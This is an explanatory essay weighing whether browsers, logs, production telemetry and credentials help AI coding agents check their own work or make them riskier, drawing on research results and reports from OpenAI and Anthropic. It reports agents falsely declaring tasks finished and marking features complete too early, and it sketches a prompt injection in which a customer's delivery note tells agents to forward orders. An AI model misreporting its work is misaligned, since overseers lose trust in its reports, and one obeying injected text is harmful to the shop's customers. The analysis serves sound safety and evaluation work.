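# Whether richer observation tools make AI agents better at checking their own work or more dangerous

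## What does an agent need to see to check its own work?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software tools, reading the results and using them to choose its next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate websites. Agents often report that they have finished a task when they have not, so developers have given them observation tools, such as browsers, screenshots, log searches and database queries, to find out what their work did. These tools can also expose the agent to text written by an attacker, or give it access to passwords and live systems. How much an agent should be able to see depends on how it runs and what makes it stop.

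### The loop and where it stops

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, permissions and instructions and runs its actions.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a message to the user. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. A single request can take hundreds of rounds. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a 2026 set of UT Austin course slides,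 describes one round in which the model chooses to run the tests. The harness checks the command against its policy, the operating system executes it, and the model's next input includes the line "2 failed, 14 passed".

The basic agent loop ends when the model sends a message instead of a tool call. In Bolin's example, the model writes "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and the harness returns control to the user. The loop would end the same way if the file didn't exist. A developer can add a further requirement, such as tests that must pass or approval from an evaluator agent, which is a second agent that judges the first one's work.

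Self-verification is the agent's attempt to find out, before it sends that message, whether its result meets the task. This check can be minimal. The UT Austin slides quote the software company LangChain on an agent that wrote a solution, reread the code, judged it fine and stopped. Rereading may catch a mistake, but it gives the agent no new information about what the code does when it runs.

### State, observation and conclusion

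Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's transcript, the full record of its messages and tool calls, from the outcome. If an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight, the message is part of the transcript, and the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The true state of the system, the observation a tool returned, and the conclusion the agent drew and reported can each differ from the others.

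Researchers often model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of acting without a full view of the situation. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses a version in which S is the set of true states, including database contents and the user's preferences, A is the set of actions, and O is the set of observations, meaning everything the agent gets back from its tools and its user. An action *a* in state *s* produces a new state T(*s*, *a*), which the agent never sees directly. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) adds a belief *b*ₜ, the agent's estimate of the state at step *t*, formed from the previous belief *b*ₜ₋₁ and the new observation *o*ₜ. A language model usually doesn't store such beliefs separately. Its next step depends on the conversation so far, and Bolin explains that Codex replaces even that record with a shorter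 one when the conversation grows too long.

The most damaging mismatch is false success, in which the agent says it finished the task but the system's state shows it didn't. Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs from a customer-service benchmark in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* and found false success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones. The share was 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state independently. This contrast suggests that independent checks may reduce false success, though Advani cautions that one such setting cannot establish the cause.

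An observation can be false. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built copies of well-known websites and deliberately altered them. In one task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. It submitted the return and received a forged success response, while the server's records stayed unchanged. It then declared the task finished at step 5 without opening the order. In 75% of the failures by six browser agents on the altered sites, the agent similarly ended the run although a required change was missing. The sites were designed so that an agent could discover the true state by looking again.

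Agents also sometimes complete a task without reporting that they have. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated houses with only a camera view. They measured how often each agent reached the goal, and how often it both reached the goal and gave a correct final report. Two models reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. The first did both in 37.1% of episodes and the second in 17.4%, largely because the second tended to use up its allotted steps without filing a report.

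Observation tools let an agent observe more, but the model still has to draw conclusions from what it observes.

### A checkout that charges twice

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to fix a checkout that charges some customers twice. *Because nobody likes being charged twice*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, describes how this happens. A customer presses "Pay", the connection drops, and the customer refreshes the page and tries again. Meanwhile, the shop's server resends the original request because it didn't get a response in time. Two requests reach Stripe, and each produces a charge.

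The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to every attempt at the same purchase. If Stripe receives a second request with the same key, it returns the first response and makes no new charge. However, software outside the main application, such as the load balancer that distributes incoming traffic, may resend a request without its key, and Stripe then treats it as a new purchase. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* suggests deriving the key from something like the shopping cart's identifier, which guards against a customer submitting twice.

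Now suppose the agent finds the server's retry code, generates a random key for each press of the button, and writes a test that passes. This fixes the server's retry, but a customer who presses the button twice is still charged twice, because the second press gets a new key. Whether the agent can discover this depends on what it can access.

### Five levels of access

Level 1 is the source code and its tests. The agent can trace the path of a payment, notice that the retry has no key, and simulate a timeout against a stand-in for Stripe. Tests cover the failures somebody thought of, and here the agent thought only of the server's retry. Willison's *Agentic manual testing* describes more basic failures that tests can miss, such as a program that crashes on startup or leaves a crucial element off the page.

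At level 2, the agent uses a running copy of the shop through a browser. It can press "Pay", reload the page halfway through, press "Pay" again and see two orders in the customer's account. This shows it the assembled product as a customer would see it. But it still sees only web pages, and a page that shows one confirmation can hide two payment requests.

Level 3 adds that copy's logs, which record events as the software runs. The agent can count the requests that left the server, compare their keys and find which component sent the second one. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that an OpenAI team gave Codex both levels, with a separate copy of the application and its logs for each change. But the agent still sees only the copy. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, card networks process no payments in Stripe's test environment, and test and live records are inaccessible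 to one another. If the faulty load balancer exists only in the live shop, the agent can't find it by checking the copy.

Level 4 gives the agent read-only access to telemetry from production, the live system that real users depend on. This telemetry includes logs, metrics (counts and timings) and traces (records of one request's path through many components). The agent can now see flaky mobile connections, peak traffic and the load balancer's bare retries. It can also see whether the repair stops the duplicates, but only once the repair is live, so this level is more useful for diagnosis and follow-up than for a check before release.

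Telemetry records only what the shop's software noticed. After a timeout, the shop does not know whether the charge went through, and Stripe tells developers to treat the result of a request that returned a server error as unknown too. To find out, the agent has to retrieve the payment record from Stripe, which requires level 5, production credentials. These are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on the live systems. Level 4 also requires a login, but only for the log service. With production credentials, the agent can look up the actual charges, place a real order to test the repair, or refund a customer.

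Even when an agent checks the payment company's own records, what it sees may be out of date. Stripe warns that its search results lag behind recent changes, so a new record may appear to be missing. An agent that assumed the record didn't exist and sent the request again could create a duplicate. Fetching the record by its identifier is safer.

### Why looking is rarely passive

The browser tools that Willison describes let an agent act on a page as well as observe it, by scrolling, clicking, typing and running code. Some checks require this. An agent can't find out whether the checkout's "Pay" button charges twice without pressing it, which moves real money in the live shop but not on a test copy.

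Credentials can also let an agent act when its owner only meant to let it look. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, any person, agent or system holding an account's ordinary secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. An owner who shares that key so an agent can look up a payment also lets it send money out. Stripe offers narrower keys, which can be set to read, write or none for each kind of record, and recommends them for AI agents in particular. These keys follow the rule of least privilege, which the US standards agency NIST defines in its security glossary entry *least privilege* as restricting access to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". An owner who narrows access too far, however, may stop the check from working.

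A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which programs an agent can start, which files it can open and which networks it can reach. (Stripe also uses the word for its payments test environment, which is unrelated.) A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin points out that the one in Codex applies only to the tool Codex provides for running commands, and that tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A browser or log search tool that a user adds from another supplier could therefore run outside the sandbox.

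Reading also carries risk even when no tool writes anything, because whatever a tool returns becomes the model's next input. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material that the agent will read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. NIST calls the result agent hijacking. Its examples are agents that send out a user's sensitive data or download and run malicious code. In the shop, a customer could type a sentence into the delivery-notes box telling AI agents to forward recent orders to an outside address. If the shop logs the contents of that box, an agent at level 4 will read the sentence while looking for double charges.

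Researchers measure this danger with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attack scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The two versions can differ greatly. An attack that works on one try in ten in each of twenty scenarios has a rate of 10% by attempt and 100% by scenario, because it succeeds at least once in each. NIST adds that results for particular tasks can also be informative, since an average can hide a serious failure in one task, such as the attacker getting the customer list.

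### The two positions

The argument for richer observation starts with how an agent decides that it has finished. If it cannot see the result, it is guessing, even though it reports the guess as fact. In Lopopolo's words, anything an agent cannot reach while it runs "effectively doesn't exist" for it. If only the load balancer causes a double charge, every check that leaves it out will miss the bug, and customers will discover it. On this view, withholding access leaves a human reviewer to check the real outcome, and the reviewer may not have time.

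The argument against richer observation tools is that each new source an agent can read is another place for a stranger to leave instructions, which reach the agent through the same channel as its evidence. Observations closer to the real outcome are more likely to require real customers' data, a live system and credentials that can change it. Better checks also give people a reason to leave the agent alone for longer, so when it goes wrong, through an attack or an honest mistake, it has more power and nobody is watching. On this view, a person can find and correct a false report of success later, but a leaked customer list or a payout to a thief may be impossible to undo.

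## Why would seeing results make an agent more reliable?

An agent that rereads its work still relies on the assumptions it started from. Suppose the agent repairing the shop's checkout believes that only the server resends payments. Rereading the repair gives the agent no reason to drop that belief, because the repair is based on it. If the agent presses "Pay" twice on a running copy and finds two orders, it has a reason to drop the belief.

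If an agent judges its work only by its own reasoning, any false assumption behind the work can also distort the judgement. Observation tools give the agent information from outside that reasoning, such as a test result, a rendered page or a log entry. When a result differs from what the agent expected, it has evidence that something is wrong and often a hint about where to look.

Rereading can still help, because a model doesn't draw every conclusion its material supports on the first pass, and a second pass gives it more time to think. But more thinking only settles questions whose answers follow from what the model already has, so it can't settle whether the shop's load balancer resends requests without their keys.

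### What makes a check informative

A check can help an agent tell working repairs from broken ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 repairs and 60 of them work. It runs a test that passes 95% of the working repairs (57) and 20% of the broken ones (8). A repair that passes the test has an 88% chance of working (57 out of 65), up from 60% before the test. Of the 35 repairs that fail, only 3 work.

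Bayes' rule gives the general form. If *p* is the chance that the work is good before the check, *g* the chance that good work passes and *b* the chance that bad work passes, then

P(good | pass) = *pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

When *g* and *b* are equal, they cancel and the answer is *p*. If an agent rereads its repairs and approves 90% of them whether or not they work, it approves 54 working repairs and 36 broken ones. The share of approved repairs that work is still 60%, so the agent's approval is no evidence that a repair works.

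This difference affects the finished work. Suppose the agent redoes every repair that its check rejects, and its second attempts work as often as its first. With the informative test, it redoes 35 repairs, 21 of which then work, and the total number of working repairs rises from 60 to 78. With the uninformative rereading, it redoes 10 repairs, 6 of which already worked. Six of the new attempts work, so the total stays at 60. A check that rejected good work more often than bad would lower the total.

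In practice nobody tells the agent what *g* and *b* are, but it can at least find out whether its check fails on the broken version by running the check before changing anything. In *Your agent is blindfolded*, Lajili (2026), an engineer at the coding-agent company Poolside, recommends that an agent reproduce a bug before it edits any code, to establish that it can reach the failure and recognise it. This matters most in old applications, where code that looks relevant may no longer be in use or may depend on something the agent hasn't opened.

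In the checkout, a test that simulates only the server's retry will pass even if the repaired code still charges customers twice when they press the button twice. Running that test ten more times adds nothing, because no run includes a double press. The agent would have much better evidence if a double press produced two charges before the repair and one after it.

### What happened when models checked themselves

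Researchers tested the claim about rereading before coding agents became common. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models a question, asked them to review their answer, and then asked the question again with the review attached. The models received no outside feedback, a condition the researchers called intrinsic self-correction. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Every model was less accurate after two reviews than before the first on every benchmark the researchers tried.

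Earlier work had found large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that some of those gains came from using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When they did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test rose to 89.7%. In terms of the example above, the answer key is a perfect check because it passes all the good work and none of the bad. Without the key, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answers to the mathematics problems, but when it changed one, it was more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one.

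They also found that some apparent self-correction came from a poor first instruction. In one writing task from an earlier study, the model learned only at the review stage that it had to use all the listed words. Putting that requirement in the original prompt produced better results than the published self-correction method, and adding the review step then made the text worse. Tests of observation tools could have the same problem, since a prompt to check the work may also give the agent more information about the task.

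Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, gave models something outside themselves to check against. The model answers, consults a tool, writes a critique based on what the tool returned, and revises, for up to three or four rounds. The tool was Google search for factual questions, a Python interpreter for mathematics, and a commercial toxicity scorer for a task in which the model had to continue a text without becoming offensive. They also ran the procedure with the tool removed, so that the model had to critique from its own knowledge. These are their results for ChatGPT, in percent:

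| Task | First answer | Critique without tool | Critique with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| Ambiguous factual questions (AmbigNQ) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8k) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Mathematics with tables (TabMWP) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Chance of a toxic continuation (lower is better) | 19.2 | 22.3 | 4.0 |

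Search clearly helped on the factual questions, where it supplied facts the model lacked. The interpreter added only one or two points on the mathematics, probably because it reported error messages and the program's output, and a program with faulty reasoning can run without errors and print a plausible number. The toxicity result is less impressive than it looks, because Gou and colleagues used the same scorer to guide the revisions and to grade them.

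### What has changed since 2023

Rereading their own answers now helps models more than it used to. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on six benchmarks and found that a second look with no outside feedback improved the models' pooled results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a formula holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65%. On average, the second look removed about two thirds of the models' errors and almost never made a correct solution wrong.

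The second look still helped overall on multiple-choice questions written by experts, which offer no such easy check, but it made more correct answers wrong. DeepSeek V3.1 changed 15% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 10.6% and 9.3%, so the changes nearly cancelled out. This model was the strongest in the study and generally gained less than the others. Stav and colleagues suggest it had less room to improve or already corrected itself while reasoning towards its first answer.

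The method has other limits. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes self-correction without outside signals as brittle and mostly suited to large models, and *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models tend to be less accurate when they self-correct at greater length. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare a second look with sampling several answers and taking a vote. Huang and colleagues found that voting beat a debate between copies of a model when both used the same number of responses.

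So the unqualified claim that models can't correct themselves is out of date. A second look helps most when the model already has everything it needs to decide whether the answer is right, and this narrower claim still supports observation tools. A logic formula is entirely in the prompt, whereas a web shop's behaviour depends on browsers, servers and other companies' systems. Stav and colleagues didn't test code writing.

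### OpenAI's million lines

Lopopolo describes the best-known attempt to build a whole working environment around this idea. Starting from an empty repository in late August 2025, a team at OpenAI had Codex write every line of an internal software product, including its tests and documentation. After five months the repository held about a million lines of code, and Codex and its supervisors had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program). Three engineers directed the work at first and seven by the end, averaging 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product, and the team estimated that the work took a tenth of the time it would have by hand.

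Codex soon produced changes faster than people could test them, so the team gave it tools to do more of the testing itself. Each change got its own bootable copy of the application. Codex controlled that copy through Chrome's developer interface, which let it click through pages, take screenshots and read the page's structure. To check a fix, it recorded the state of the page, triggered the faulty behaviour, recorded the state again and watched for errors while the program ran. Then it changed the code, restarted the application and repeated the check until the problem was gone.

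Each copy also had its own store of logs, metrics and traces, which lasted until the task ended. Codex could search this store with query languages. Lopopolo writes that this made it practical to give instructions such as "ensure service startup completes in under 800ms".

Without the store, an agent can read the startup code, find a step that looks slow and remove it, but it can't tell whether startup now takes 700 milliseconds or 1,900. With the store, the agent can restart the service, look up the time between launch and readiness, and compare it with 800 milliseconds. If startup took 1,100, a trace can show which step took longest. The agent can then change that step, restart the service and measure again. Anthropic similarly advises users of its own coding agent to state a metric and a threshold so that it's clear when the work is complete.

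The measurement is possible only if somebody makes the application record its startup time. Timings also vary, so one run at 790 milliseconds doesn't show that the next will stay under the limit, and a test copy may start faster than a busy live server.

By the end of the five months, Codex could reproduce a bug from a single prompt, record a video of it, write a fix, record a second video of the application working, and merge the change. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, frequently while the engineers slept. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and other agents did nearly all the reviewing. Because the tools let Codex check its own work, the team could stop checking much of it, which is what critics of richer access worry about.

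Some problems never showed up in the running application. A clumsy duplicate of an existing function, for example, can work well in a browser. Codex copied poor patterns already in the code, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up after it. The team eventually wrote its standards down as rules and set background agents to look for violations.

### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its engineers asked Claude to build a copy of the company's chat website over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Even Opus 4.5, then a leading coding model, tended to attempt too much at once and leave features half built. Later in a project, a new session sometimes saw that earlier ones had made progress and declared the whole job done.

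The engineers had the first session write a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and mark all of them as failing. Later sessions worked on one feature at a time and could change its mark only after testing it.

Claude still marked features as complete too early. It ran unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and sent requests directly to the development server, but it could miss that a feature didn't work for a user. When the engineers explicitly told it to test through a browser as a person would, it mostly did this well. Anthropic gives no figures but says this improved Claude's performance dramatically, because Claude could find and fix bugs that weren't apparent from the code. Claude also began each new session by opening a chat, sending a message and waiting for a reply, to check that the site still worked after the previous session.

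The browser tool couldn't show Claude the alert boxes that a browser itself draws on top of a page, and features that relied on those boxes tended to have more bugs. This supports the argument rather well, because Claude had the same skill and instructions for these features but couldn't see the result. However, the observation was made in passing, without a count.

### What the two reports can support

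Neither company ran a control group. Besides changing what Codex could see, OpenAI's team reorganised the documentation, imposed a strict structure on the code, wrote automatic checks to enforce that structure and added agents as reviewers. Anthropic introduced browser testing together with an explicit instruction to use it, in addition to the feature list. Any of these changes could account for part of the improvement. Isolating the effect of seeing the running application would require giving the same agent the same tasks with and without access to it.

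OpenAI's figures also measure output, not reliability. Lopopolo doesn't say how many of the 1,500 merged changes introduced bugs, how many the team had to undo, or how often Codex wrongly reported success. The team chose to merge quickly and fix mistakes afterwards, and a team that works this way can produce a lot of code with a fairly high error rate.

Both companies sell coding agents and gain when customers trust the agents with longer jobs. Their accounts may still be accurate, and both include unflattering details. But a company is more likely to publish a project that went well, and readers can't tell how many similar ones didn't. Lopopolo warns that Codex's ability to carry a feature from prompt to merge "should not be assumed to generalize without similar investment". The team had also designed its repository for Codex from the first day, which isn't possible for someone with an existing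 codebase, such as the owner of a ten-year-old web shop.

The results may also soon be out of date. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that it had moved the judging to a separate evaluator agent, and that a newer model no longer needed some of the earlier harness. A browser check that caught frequent mistakes by Opus 4.5 might add less to a model that makes fewer of them, though even a better model can't see an alert box that its tools don't show.

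The OpenAI account describes limited access, though it is sometimes read as a case for giving agents broad access. In the web shop example, the team's work corresponds to levels 2 and 3, a running copy and that copy's logs. Codex wrote the files that define the production dashboards, but the logs and metrics Lopopolo describes it querying came from the isolated copies. The account therefore supports giving an agent a disposable copy of the application to test, but offers no evidence that the agent also needs production telemetry or live credentials.

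## How much does access to the running application help?

OpenAI and Anthropic changed several things at once when they gave their agents a browser, so their accounts don't show what effect the browser had by itself. Researchers have since tested this more directly by giving the same model the same tasks with different views of the software.

*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 105 tasks in which an agent has to repair or adapt an application. The tasks cover websites (36), games (29), mobile apps (20) and DevOps, the work of running and monitoring online services (20). With code-only access, an agent could read and edit the source, build the program, run the available tests and write its own scripts, but it couldn't open the running application. With hybrid access, it could also take screenshots of the application and control it with a mouse and keyboard. The researchers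 ran the same hidden tests on the finished code in both conditions.

OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra did best, with its average success rate across the four domains rising from about 11% with code-only access to 59.9% with hybrid access. All eight models that attempted every domain in both conditions had a higher average with hybrid access. Most of the gain has little to do with agents checking their work, so these results support letting agents see what they build less strongly than they appear to.

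### Three benefits of seeing the application

A running application can help an agent learn the requirement, find the fault or confirm the repair. Suppose an agent reads on the web shop's settings page that business customers may deliberately place the same order twice. It has learned that its repair must still allow this. If it presses "Pay" twice and sees two orders, it has found the fault. If it repeats the test after changing the code and sees one order, it has some confirmation that the repair works.

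Only the last of these is self-verification, although an agent that has reproduced a fault also knows what to test after repairing it. The benefits also need different amounts of access. The shop's owner can tell the agent about business customers without giving it a browser, but nobody can know in advance whether the agent's repair will work.

### Learning the requirement

Wang and colleagues labelled each task by where its requirements appeared. In 42 source-specified tasks, the instruction and the readable code defined the correct behaviour. In the other 63, part of the requirement appeared only in other materials, such as a drawing imported into the app or a policy displayed by a running service. These are the success rates in percent, with the average taken over the eight models:

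| Tasks | Number | Average, code only | Average, hybrid | GPT-6-Astra, code only | GPT-6-Astra, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, source-specified | 22 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 27.3 | 54.5 |
| Game, source-specified | 20 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Web, other materials | 14 | 8.9 | 50.9 | 28.6 | 85.7 |
| Game, other materials | 9 | 2.8 | 26.4 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| DevOps, other materials | 20 | 0.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
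| Mobile, other materials | 20 | 0.6 | 39.4 | 0.0 | 55.0 |

Hybrid access made almost no difference on average when the code and instructions specified the task. GPT-6-Astra solved 15 tasks with code-only access and 62 with hybrid access, and 41 of the 47 additional tasks depended on other materials.

With code-only access, agents mostly lacked the information they needed for those tasks. One mobile app had to animate gears shown in an assembly drawing, which agents could open only inside the running app. Testing the code couldn't reveal which gear should drive which. With hybrid access, GPT-6-Astra worked out all 23 connections from the drawing. GPT-5.6-Sol, the runner-up overall, saw the same drawing but connected two gear assemblies to the wrong rim, so its gears moved incorrectly.

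Simpler measures might provide much of this benefit. For example, an owner could attach the gear drawing to the original request. In five of the game tasks, the project already contained the picture that explained the requirement, but the code-only agents couldn't view images. Other requirements are harder to include in a request because the agent has to infer them from how a system behaves. In one DevOps task, some senders used "+6" to mean "add six" and others to mean "set the value to six". Only GPT-6-Astra solved the task, by watching how the service handled each sender's opening signals.

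The labels record where a requirement appeared, so they can't show how much hybrid access also helped agents diagnose problems and check their work on the same tasks. The researchers also selected tasks with relevant evidence on the screen, so the gain of nearly 49 percentage points is a poor estimate of what a browser would add to ordinary programming, where much of the work has no visible interface.

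### Why Claude Sonnet 5 appeared to get worse

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 seems to be an exception. With hybrid access, its official success rate fell from 8.3% to zero on web tasks and from 6.9% to 3.4% on games. Its code got better, however. It correctly repaired 18 of the 36 web tasks, up from 3, but none of the 18 counted as an official success.

The explanation is the scoring rule. For each attempt, Wang and colleagues calculate

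S = P × U

where P is 1 if the code passes the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if the agent used only the permitted tools and met the domain's rules on evidence, which for hybrid access on web and mobile tasks include looking at a screenshot. A correct repair with U = 0 therefore scores zero. When the researchers examined tasks that Sonnet 5 and a smaller OpenAI model had solved with code-only access but lost with hybrid access, they found four correct repairs among them. In those cases the agent had sent requests directly to the application or read the page's underlying structure.

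This rule makes sense in a study of what agents can do with a screen. But an agent that reads a page's structure is still observing the running application, so Sonnet 5's result doesn't show that observation made it worse at programming.

The rule also affects the finding that hybrid access added nothing on source-specified web tasks. Only 14 web tasks depended on other materials, so at least 4 of Sonnet 5's 18 correct repairs were on source-specified tasks. With code-only access it made 3 correct repairs on such tasks, and its official hybrid score on them was zero. Across the eight models, the published totals imply that the rate of correct repairs on source-specified web tasks rose by between 3 and 20 percentage points. Wang and colleagues don't publish the breakdown that would narrow this range. On games the rule cancelled only five correct repairs, so the average change on source-specified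 games is small whether or not those repairs are counted.

GPT-6-Astra lost no repairs to the rule, and its successes on source-specified web tasks rose from 6 to 12. It solved 5 of 20 source-specified games in both conditions. These comparisons use one attempt per task, and results vary between attempts. GPT-6-Astra solved 37.9% of all the games on its first attempt but averaged 50.6% over three, so a difference of two or three tasks is weak evidence of a real effect.

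Some source-specified tasks also need no screen. Claude Fable 5 fixed a bug in a version of the puzzle game 2048 where a key held down during a restart could change the new board. With access only to the code, it wrote a script that loaded the game's modules, simulated the key presses and timers, and compared the resulting boards. The text output contained everything a player would have seen.

### Finding the fault

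In *Coding with Eyes*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how much a screen helps agents find faults from how much it helps them fix those faults. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash 984 tasks, each to write a desktop application from a written instruction and screenshots of a real one. In their system, one agent operates the finished program and reports bugs, a second edits the code, and a third coordinates them.

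When all the agents worked from text such as source code and command output, the system completed 24.79% of the tasks. Letting the agent that finds bugs see and operate the program raised this to 27.64%, or about 28 more tasks. Also giving the agent that fixes them a screenshot of each bug raised it to 28.29%, or about 6 more. The fixing agent already has a written description of the bug, which is probably enough for most repairs.

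The gain from finding bugs combines the effects of seeing the program and clicking on it, so screenshots alone might have added less. Visual access also raised the average cost of a task from 13.5 to 20.6 cents. The study's finer-grained scores are less reliable because two of the scores listed for the middle version are identical to those for Cursor, a separate coding agent, which suggests a copying error.

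An agent may also know that its work has failed without knowing why. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) studied this situation in *WatchPoint*, using 50 web projects, each a sequence of 20 tasks. The agent had two attempts at each task and couldn't continue with the project if both failed. After a failed first attempt, it normally received only the error messages from the tests. With WatchPoint, a diagnostic model also wrote two short scripts, one to operate the page in a browser and one to inspect the files and servers. The agent received the scripts' output along with the error messages.

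MiniMax M2.7, the weaker of the two main coding models in the study, repaired 38 of 66 failed tasks (57.6%) with these readings. In a separate run with only error messages, it repaired 45.1% of failed tasks on the same kinds of project. At that rate it would have repaired about 30 of the 66, so the readings added roughly eight repairs. This comparison is rough because the two runs didn't fail on the same tasks. But on projects where Yang and colleagues left the diagnostics off, the two runs had almost equal repair rates, at about 46%, which makes the comparison more credible.

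The effect on whole projects was small, with the share of all 1,000 tasks completed rising from 26.6% to 28.1%. One early failure can remove many later tasks from the count, and this noise obscures the benefit.

Yang and colleagues also had two graduate students inspect the pages and write feedback in place of the scripts. The agent repaired 44% of the failed tasks with one student's feedback and 62% with the other's. The less helpful student sometimes wrote comments such as "I think it's fine". Because the test involved only two students and a handful of simple projects, it shows only that the scripts helped roughly as much as people making a modest effort.

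The diagnostics may have harmed the performance of GLM-5, a stronger coding model. It completed 44.5% of all tasks with the error messages alone and 37.7% when GPT-5.4 also supplied diagnostics. Some of the diagnostic scripts opened the wrong address and returned irrelevant readings. Others found a real symptom but pointed to the wrong cause, and GLM-5 then changed code that had been working. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is better to withhold feedback from a model that can correct itself without it. They acknowledge that the drop is within the range of variation between runs, so their conclusion is a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

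### The form of the feedback

An early version of WatchPoint had a model interpret the browser's readings before passing them to the coding agent. On a calculator project, this model invented a page title and several server errors, and the number of tasks the agent completed at the first attempt fell from 11 to 4 out of 20. Yang and colleagues eliminated the problem by removing the interpretation step and passing on the raw readings, such as the value of a layout setting. A model still decided what to measure.

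Raw readings can leave an agent with a lot of comparing to do. *LiveWorkspace* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several forms of feedback on GPT-5.2, which had to make a web page match a target design. The software describes the target and the current page in the same format, listing each element's position, text, colour and layout. It can then list the differences, such as a heading that is too small, and point to the code responsible for each element.

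Every version started from the same flawed pages, which had an average similarity score of 91.2 out of 100, and had one round of repairs:

| Feedback given to the model | Differences repaired (%) | New defects per page | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 34.0 | 14.6 | 91.6 |
| Descriptions of target and current page | 11.8 | 2.4 | 90.0 |
| Both descriptions and a list of differences | 46.3 | 4.9 | 91.9 |
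| All of these and code locations | 53.8 | 5.1 | 93.1 |

Adding the list raised the repair rate from 11.8% to 46.3%, even though the model could in principle have worked out every item from the two descriptions. Screenshots led to more repairs than the descriptions alone, but also to far more new defects.

The jump in the repair rate exaggerates the benefit. Xiao and colleagues count a repair when the model removes a difference between the two descriptions, so the model could see from the list exactly what they would count. The similarity score, which comes from a separate evaluation, rose by only 1.9 points when they added the list, though it was higher than with screenshots.

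Software can only produce a list like this if somebody has specified the correct result. The owner of the web shop has no picture of a correct checkout, but could state that each purchase should create one payment. A script could then report "expected 1, found 2", and the agent wouldn't have to notice the duplicate in a long page of orders.

### Confirming the repair

Some of the best evidence that agents benefit from seeing their own results comes from animation, where it's hard to judge the result from the code. In *AnimWeb-Bench*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recreate 124 real animated web pages from videos. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, often shrank the video's frames and tiled them into a single image, which could hide small changes. When they told it to look at each frame at full size as well, all eight of its similarity scores improved, by 7% to 22%.

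Zhang and colleagues then gave Codex a tool to record its own page, so it could compare the recording with the original and revise its code. This raised the four animation scores by a further 4% to 7%, and changed the scores for static appearance by between −0.3% and 2.5%. So Codex gained more from studying the target closely than from seeing its own output. These are relative improvements in similarity, and don't measure how many pages a customer would have accepted. The researchers also wrote the instruction about frames after studying Codex's behaviour on the same pages, and they present both changes as a way to locate the problem, not as a finished method.

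One of the source-specified web tasks in *CUA-SWE*, involving a drawing tool that let users resize and select objects inside a frame, shows how checking after an edit can help. GPT-6-Astra repaired the resizing, then dragged an object beyond the edge of its frame and found that it could no longer select the object. It changed the code again, repeated the drag and passed the hidden tests. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 also repaired the resizing, but submitted code that still had the selection fault.

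To see how common such checks were, Wang and colleagues reviewed a sample of attempts, including 116 in which an agent with hybrid access had edited the code. They recorded whether the agent tested the relevant behaviour on the screen after its last substantial edit. The estimated success rates, in percent, were:

| Domain | Tested after last edit | Did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 45.8 | 5.7 |
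| Game | 16.6 | 12.8 |
| DevOps | 68.1 | 5.9 |
| Mobile | 83.7 | 10.6 |

The final check can't account for the whole difference. An agent that finds a task easy has time left to test its repair, while one that's struggling may keep editing until it reaches its limit. Stronger models may also be more likely both to test and to succeed. In 13 of the 31 game attempts, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the agent had tested its last edit, so the games row is especially uncertain.

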